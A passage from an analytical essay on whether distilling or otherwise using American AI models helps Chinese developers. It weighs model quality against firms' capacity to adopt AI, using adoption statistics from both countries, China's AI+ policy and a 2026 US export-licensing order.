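where std is the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, each success gets a value of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The software then makes the successful attempts more likely and the others less so. An older method trained a second large model to predict how well an attempt ought to go, and GRPO does without it.

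Both methods save computing power, but Epoch AI points out that the largest changes of direction, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. Lambert similarly thinks Chinese teams are exceptionally good at careful work on problems that someone else has shown to be solvable, and more willing than American researchers to do unglamorous work to improve the final model. Several research leaders he met wanted a more adventurous culture, but some doubted it would come soon.

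Choosing and mixing a teacher model's answers takes the same skills, and Lambert is sure that Chinese developers are innovating here. According to 虎嗅网, as many as nine in ten of DeepSeek's researchers work on data, and few study algorithms. Good answers from a teacher model save such people time, but they don't make a weak team strong.

### Models that do researchers' work

That conclusion depends on the teacher model supplying only training data. A model that can write code and plan experiments can do some of the researchers' work. Its user then gets some of the benefit of know-how that isn't written in any of its answers.

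Chinese developers already use American models this way. Claude is nominally unavailable in China, but every researcher who discussed tools with Lambert mentioned building software with it. Some also used their own companies' coding tools, and few mentioned Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. His interviews show that the practice is common but don't measure how much work Claude saved.

An engineer whose training run keeps failing can give Claude the code and error log and ask for a repair. If the repair draws on published papers, Claude has only saved the engineer some reading. But developers also improve their models by having them practise on real programming problems, and a model may learn from this what usually goes wrong, much as an engineer does. Customers can use this skill without anyone having written it down, and to that extent tacit knowledge can pass through an API in the form of individual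 repairs.

The rival can benefit without training on the answers, so this use isn't distillation in the strict sense. It also leaves the rival dependent on the provider. When the account closes, the rival loses the assistant but keeps the repaired code and whatever its engineers learned.

How much the help is worth depends on what slows research down. Suppose that a share $w$ of a project's time goes on waiting for experiments to run, and that a model makes all the other work $s$ times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

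$$\frac{1}{w + (1-w)/s}$$

Suppose a model makes all research work except waiting for computation five times as fast. At a company with plenty of chips, where waiting takes 20% of the time, projects would go about 2.8 times as fast. At a company with few chips, where waiting takes 60%, they would go only about 1.5 times as fast. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why Epoch AI expects automated research to favour companies with more computing power. In April 2026, it judged the gains at the leading companies to be perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

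American developers limit this use mainly through their existing bans on access from China and on using outputs to build competing models. Lambert notes that no smaller developer has faced action for building a competing model. Both bans are hard to enforce against someone asking for help with a training script, because the request looks like ordinary programming. Toner warns that stricter filters would probably block legitimate customers too.

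Withholding models is more effective. Toner observes that the leading companies increasingly automate their own work, sometimes with unreleased models, so a rival that overcomes every other barrier may still have to work with weaker models than the leaders use.

A shortage of researchers may not be holding Chinese developers back for now. 虎嗅网 reports that when an algorithm team at one of these companies is idle while it waits for chips, the whole team can be put to work labelling data.

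## Whether copied capability becomes economic strength

Suppose a company that makes pump parts wants an AI model to decide when to service its machines. Engineers have to fit the machines with sensors, type years of handwritten repair notes into a database and connect the model to both. Managers have to rearrange shifts so that mechanics are free when a machine needs them, and decide who is responsible if the model is wrong and the production line stops. If the mechanics don't trust the model, they will keep servicing machines on a fixed schedule, and the company will gain nothing.

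A rival can get a sensible plan for all this from an American model, but it can't get the engineers, the database or the new shifts, because those belong to companies. The capacity to adopt AI, like chips, therefore can't be copied through a model's answers.

Copying a model's answers doesn't give a country workers like Yuan Wenkai. In an interview with The Wire China, Ding describes him as a graduate of an ordinary vocational school in Guangdong who became an expert in managing automation at a warehouse of 4PX, a logistics company that Alibaba controls. Ding thinks a country's readiness for AI depends largely on how many such people it has, though he doesn't expect Yuan to invent a new kind of AI.

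### What a small copied model can do for a factory

A copied model can still make adoption easier. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding (2024) cites three reasons from the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone why many Chinese companies weren't really using large models: the models did poorly on specific industrial tasks, adapting them cost a lot in labour and usage fees, and companies had no good way to compare the many models.

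Distillation helps with the first two problems. A small student model can do well on a narrow topic that its training examples cover thoroughly, and it is cheap to run. Memory is a rough guide to the cost, because a computer has to hold all of a model's weights in memory to run it at a useful speed. At one byte per weight, a model with 7 billion weights needs 7 gigabytes, which fits on a graphics card made for video games. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, needs at least nine H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026), so it needs at least 35 H100s.

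A factory can therefore keep a small model in its own building. That is useful in China, where large state-owned companies have hesitated to move their data to outside cloud services for fear of leaks, according to Ding. Some adopters do the distilling themselves. AsiaOne describes a February 2026 paper in which researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had OpenAI's GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, and used the plans to help train a smaller model.

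But the teacher model needn't be American. DeepSeek distilled R1 into small Qwen models, and any Chinese company can do the same with a Chinese open-weight model. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* credits DeepSeek's open licence and free chatbot with removing cost and technical barriers to using AI. Outputs from American models help only where the best available Chinese teacher does the job badly, which is unlikely for reading invoices and more likely for long software projects.

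Ding's simplest explanation for slow adoption in China is that companies in poorer places have less money to spend on new technology. Cheap models ease this problem, though perhaps only slightly. Suppose the pump company's project costs 1 million yuan, with 100,000 going to the model and the rest to sensors, software and staff time. A free model would cut the total cost by only 10%.

### Better models or wider use

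If $a$ is the share of a country's work that uses AI and $s$ is the average saving on that work, then

$$\text{gain} = a \times s$$

Suppose a country uses AI for 10% of its work, and AI cuts the cost of that work by 20%. The country can either copy a better model or use its current one in more of its economy.

| Change | Share of work using AI | Saving on that work | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 2.0% |
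| A better copied model | 10% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Twice as much use | 20% | 20% | 4.0% |
| Both | 20% | 25% | 5.0% |

With these invented numbers, doubling the share adds four times as much gain as the better model does. The better model would have to raise the saving to 40% to match that.

The example assumes that AI saves as much on the second tenth of the economy's work as on the first. It would probably save less, since companies tend to start where AI helps most. If it saved only 10% on the second tenth, the total saving would be 3.0%, still more than the better model brings. The example also leaves out the cost of reorganising, which could be large, and assumes that companies always put the time saved to good use.

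Its most doubtful assumption is that a better model leaves the share of work unchanged and raises the saving only a little. If a clerk spends ten minutes on an invoice, and a model drafts the entry but the clerk must still spend eight minutes checking it, the saving is 20%. A somewhat better model makes fewer errors to correct, so the saving rises slightly. But once the model is reliable enough for the company to check only one invoice in ten, the average checking time falls to 0.8 minutes and the saving rises to 92%. On a tenth of the economy's work, that would be a gain of 9.2%, more than twice what the country gets by doubling its use of the older model.

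A capability threshold like this would overturn the example and make small differences between models matter a great deal. A student model that scores only a few points below its teacher could still fall below the threshold, particularly on long tasks, where student models lose most. To get past the threshold, a company needs a reliable model, and it also needs auditors, insurers and regulators to accept that one check in ten is enough.

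### How the two countries compare

Few measures of AI use cover both countries in the same way. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates individual use from data that Microsoft's products collect. The Chinese figures come from a September 2026 report by the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state agency. 郑's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！* (2026) summarises that report. For American firms, the best source is a survey the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists its results, and Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) breaks them down by firm size.

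| What it counts | Date | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product | First quarter of 2026 | 31.3% | 16.4% | Microsoft |
| Users of generative AI, as a penetration rate | Mid-2026 | no matching figure | over 50% (over 700 million people) | 郑 |
| Firms with employees that used AI in any function in the past two weeks | Two weeks to 1 November 2026 | 25.0% | no matching figure | Kent Applied |
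| The same, firms with 250 or more employees | Six-survey average to 4 October 2026 | 40.7% | no matching figure | Willison |
| Manufacturers above an official size threshold that use AI | June 2026 | no matching figure | over 30% | 郑 |
| Firms using cloud computing | 2018 | over 85% | less than half the US rate | Ding |

Microsoft's estimate of individual use in China is less than a quarter of CNNIC's. China has a little under a billion people aged 15 to 64, so Microsoft's 16.4% comes to roughly 160 million users. Microsoft probably misses many users. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) says that Microsoft's data has limited coverage of parts of China and includes only selected websites and apps. Microsoft's figure for China also rose by just 0.1 percentage points in the first quarter, the smallest rise of any economy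 it lists, whereas CNNIC found that people's use of AI assistants had more than doubled in a year.

CNNIC may count users more generously, and it is part of a government that wants to show progress. By the second quarter the American share had reached 33.0%, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The United States is therefore well ahead on Microsoft's numbers for both countries, but well behind when each country's number comes from the source that covers it best, so neither ranking can support strong conclusions.

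The numbers for firms are also hard to compare. The Chinese figure covers only manufacturers with annual sales of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million), so it leaves out small workshops. The American survey covers firms with as few as one employee, and counts a firm as an AI user only if it used AI in the past two weeks. The Chinese manufacturers' 30% is lower than the 40.7% for American firms with at least 250 employees, but many of the Chinese manufacturers are smaller, and the American firms come from every industry.

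The measured rate of AI use also depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", a wording meant to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails (Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). About 10% said yes. When the bureau asked about any business function instead, the figure rose to about 18% (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). Since October 2026, because of a presidential order, the question has asked about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was formerly called AI. The figure dipped from 24.6% to 24.2% and then rose to 25.0%, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

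### How deeply firms use it

All these figures count a company that asks a chatbot one question the same as one that has rebuilt its accounts department around AI. The best evidence on how deeply firms use AI is *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. In the survey, 69% of firms used AI. More than two-thirds of executives used it regularly, but their average use was 1.5 hours a week.

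That is less than 4% of a 40-hour week. The executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. By the formula above, with a saving of 20%, a firm would have to use AI for about 7% of all its work to achieve that gain. The forecast is therefore modest enough to be believable, but firms would have to use AI considerably more than the executives reported using it themselves.

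*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of American firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. The 69%, from about the same period, is almost four times as high. The samples and questions differ, and firm size seems to explain part of the gap, since the 18% of firms that used AI employed 32% of the workers.

For China, CNNIC reports what people use AI for but not how much of their work it does. About 76% of users ask it questions, and 32.5% use it for work summaries, meeting minutes or slides. The latter group would be more than 225 million people, but someone who uses AI for meeting minutes once a month counts the same as someone who uses it all day.

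### How Ding's evidence on China has aged

Ding's case that China is weak at adoption uses older indicators. The best known is an index from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, that combines access to digital technology with its use. China ranked 83rd, 67 places behind the United States. Ding also sorted the indicators in global science and technology indexes into measures of innovation and measures of adoption. China ranked around the top ten on innovation and averaged in the 40s on adoption.

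Ding measured the supply of engineers by counting the universities with at least one researcher who had published at an established AI conference. China had 29 and the United States 159. Ding calls this a low bar, and says it shows that China has few good AI departments beyond famous universities such as Tsinghua and Peking. But conference papers are evidence of research, and his theory is about teaching ordinary engineers. The count would probably have excluded the vocational school that trained Yuan Wenkai.

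Other indicators in his 2024 essay are more relevant. China had less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States, and a government ministry estimated the shortage at 5 million people. Between 2015 and 2019, American companies and universities co-wrote more than twice as many AI papers as their Chinese counterparts. A 2020 report found that fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized companies had begun using data-based predictions to improve their operations. Censorship and rules on where companies may store data also made foreign cloud services hard to use.

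The evidence from 2026 undermines the digital access ranking most. If half of China's people use generative AI, poor access to digital technology can't be what is holding the country back. But Ding's claim is about businesses, which adopt expensive software only when it is profitable. He never doubted that China could spread cheap consumer apps quickly, and he cites mobile payments as an example. CNNIC's figure of 700 million users is therefore little evidence of how widely businesses have adopted AI.

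Robots are another weak spot. Ding, relying partly on a 2019 report from Alibaba's research institute, lists industrial robots among the technologies Chinese firms have been slow to adopt. China has bought more industrial robots than any other country for over a decade, though its factories also employ far more people. CNNIC expects Chinese companies to make more than 100,000 humanoid robots in 2026, but some of those may go to showrooms or research laboratories and never do commercial work.

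Cloud computing and industrial software remain the strongest part of Ding's case, even though the cloud comparison dates from 2018. A factory that still keeps its repair notes on paper can't do much with any model. In December 2025 Ding was still arguing that the AI race is "less about innovation than implementation", in the words of Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025).

### China's targets and its results

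Chinese policy has moved towards Ding's advice. He complained in an interview with The Wire China that the country's leaders had learned the wrong lesson from past industrial revolutions and cared too much about being first to innovate. The government had met its targets for research spending more reliably than those for education. By May 2026, JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) was describing the two countries as taking opposite approaches, with the United States concentrating on the most advanced models and China on using good enough models everywhere.

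The main Chinese policy is "AI+", which the State Council, China's cabinet, set out in August 2025. It calls for new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In January 2026 eight government agencies added a package for manufacturing that includes support for training, fine-tuning and distilling models. The Reuters review of Chinese documents, carried by AsiaOne, found no instruction to distil American models. Beijing encourages distillation because it makes AI cheaper to run in factories.

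China could meet these targets without becoming much more productive. A worker who buys a new phone with an AI assistant might count towards the 70% and never use the assistant for work. The same is partly true of the results CNNIC reports, such as more than 120,000 high-quality datasets. The finding that over 30% of larger manufacturers use AI is more informative because it concerns businesses, but it doesn't distinguish between manufacturers that use AI to schedule the whole production line and those that use it to answer the occasional customer email.

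Ding also worries that a central government will pick the wrong technology. He notes that a national AI policy written three years earlier might have focused on computer vision, just before language models became dominant. He would rather leave such choices to provinces and companies. A policy that rewards officials for installing AI could go wrong in a similar way if they install it where installations are easy to count.

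### Whether AI will spread itself

The discussion so far has treated adoption as slow work that people have to do. Wei and Solingen raised the opposing argument that AI agents can do much of that work, and that $a$ in the formula therefore rises with model quality.

Software development has changed about as fast as this argument predicts. Microsoft reports that AI agents took part in 83,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) on the code-sharing site GitHub in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026. Some evidence also suggests that better models attract users. Between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, the share of people using AI rose from 25.9% to 37.1% in South Korea and from 16.7% to 22.5% in Japan. Microsoft attributes much of this growth to models' improvement in Korean and Japanese, and some to Japanese government policy.

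But programming is an unusually easy case. The work is already on a computer, a test can often show whether the code runs, and programmers are used to changing their tools. Hospitals have to worry about liability, and factories have to worry about machines that break.

Organisations may therefore remain the bottleneck. The United States makes the best models but ranks only 21st in Microsoft's table of AI use, which suggests that good models don't spread on their own. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore top the table without making the leading models. Even there, employees adopt AI more readily than companies reorganise around it. Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026) describes a Microsoft survey in which only 24% of AI users in Singapore thought their leaders clearly agreed on an AI strategy, slightly below the world average of 26%. Microsoft sells AI to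 companies and has an interest in telling them to reorganise, but it has no obvious reason to make Singapore look unprepared.

American firms have also adopted AI at about the pace they planned. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that about 9% of firms at the start of 2025 intended to use AI within six months, and roughly that share were using it by the end of June. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports an expected adoption rate of 22% six months after its survey, and the actual rate between May and July 2026 was 20.6% to 21.8%. Adoption would probably have exceeded managers' plans if AI agents were installing themselves.

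AI adoption by American firms may be starting to speed up. From mid-November 2025 to late July 2026, the share of firms using AI grew by about an eighth of a percentage point a week. From then until 1 November, it grew almost twice as fast. Fourteen weeks are too few to establish a trend, and the change of wording in October adds some doubt. Even at the past year's average pace, half of American firms would be using AI in a little over three years, much sooner than factories reorganised around electric motors. The adoption rate doesn't show how soon firms will change the way they work.

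Fast spread would make copying more valuable, since a rival could put a copied model to work before the next one replaced it. It would also make Ding's theory less reassuring to Washington. For now, the evidence favours the view that AI will spread slowly outside programming, but most of it comes from models that couldn't yet do long jobs alone.

### Models that a government can withdraw

A company that rebuilds its work around a model it doesn't control risks losing access to it. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government bodies in allied countries lost access without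 warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

With the weights on its own computers, the pump company would keep its maintenance system even if the developer went bankrupt or the US and Chinese governments stopped talking. Benchmarks don't measure this economic benefit of distillation. A factory may be better off relying on a weaker model that is certain to be available next year than on a stronger one that might not be.

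The benefit is limited because a downloaded model stays as it was, and the user depends on somebody else to train a better one. If Chinese developers keep their best models closed, as some have begun to, their users will be in the same position as Anthropic's customers. A government can't delete a model from a foreign company's computers, but it can forbid its own companies to use one. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that relying on open weights is more practical than most people assume, and also more exposed to politics.

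They think most countries can realistically control where a model runs, what data it sees and who may use it. Almost none can train models that keep up with the leaders, because the cost of doing so grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year.

Chinese factories had little to lose from the June order because they already couldn't officially buy these models, though it may have briefly disrupted the work of engineers who use Claude unofficially. The order gave third countries a reason to choose open-weight models, and many of the best ones are Chinese.

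### Evidence that would settle it

So far there is no clear evidence that AI has had a large effect on productivity in either country. JPMorganChase wrote in May 2026 that the gains needed to justify American investment had not yet appeared in the economy as a whole. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. In a Census Bureau survey that Tabarrok cites, 95.7% of American firms said AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months. China needs a productivity boost more than the United States does. Ding cites an estimate that growth in China's total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) fell from 2.8% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis to 0.7% in the decade after.

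An experiment could show whether better models or wider use matters more, which national statistics won't settle because both are changing at once. Researchers would divide several thousand similar companies into four groups. One would get a better model, one would get engineers and software to help it use the model it already has, one would get both, and one neither. After a year or two, the researchers would compare output per hour. On the invented numbers above, the better model alone would add 0.5 percentage points, the help alone 2, and the two together 3. If the better model alone added nearly as much as the help alone, or more, that would be evidence of a capability threshold. Running the same experiment in both countries would also show whether Chinese companies are worse at turning a given model into output.

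The June order may have accidentally created an easier test. Companies outside the United States that relied on Anthropic's two best models had to switch to something weaker, while similar companies running open-weight models were unaffected. Records of both groups' invoices, software releases and hours worked from those weeks still exist. If the first group's output hardly fell, the most advanced models weren't yet giving them much that a good copy couldn't have.
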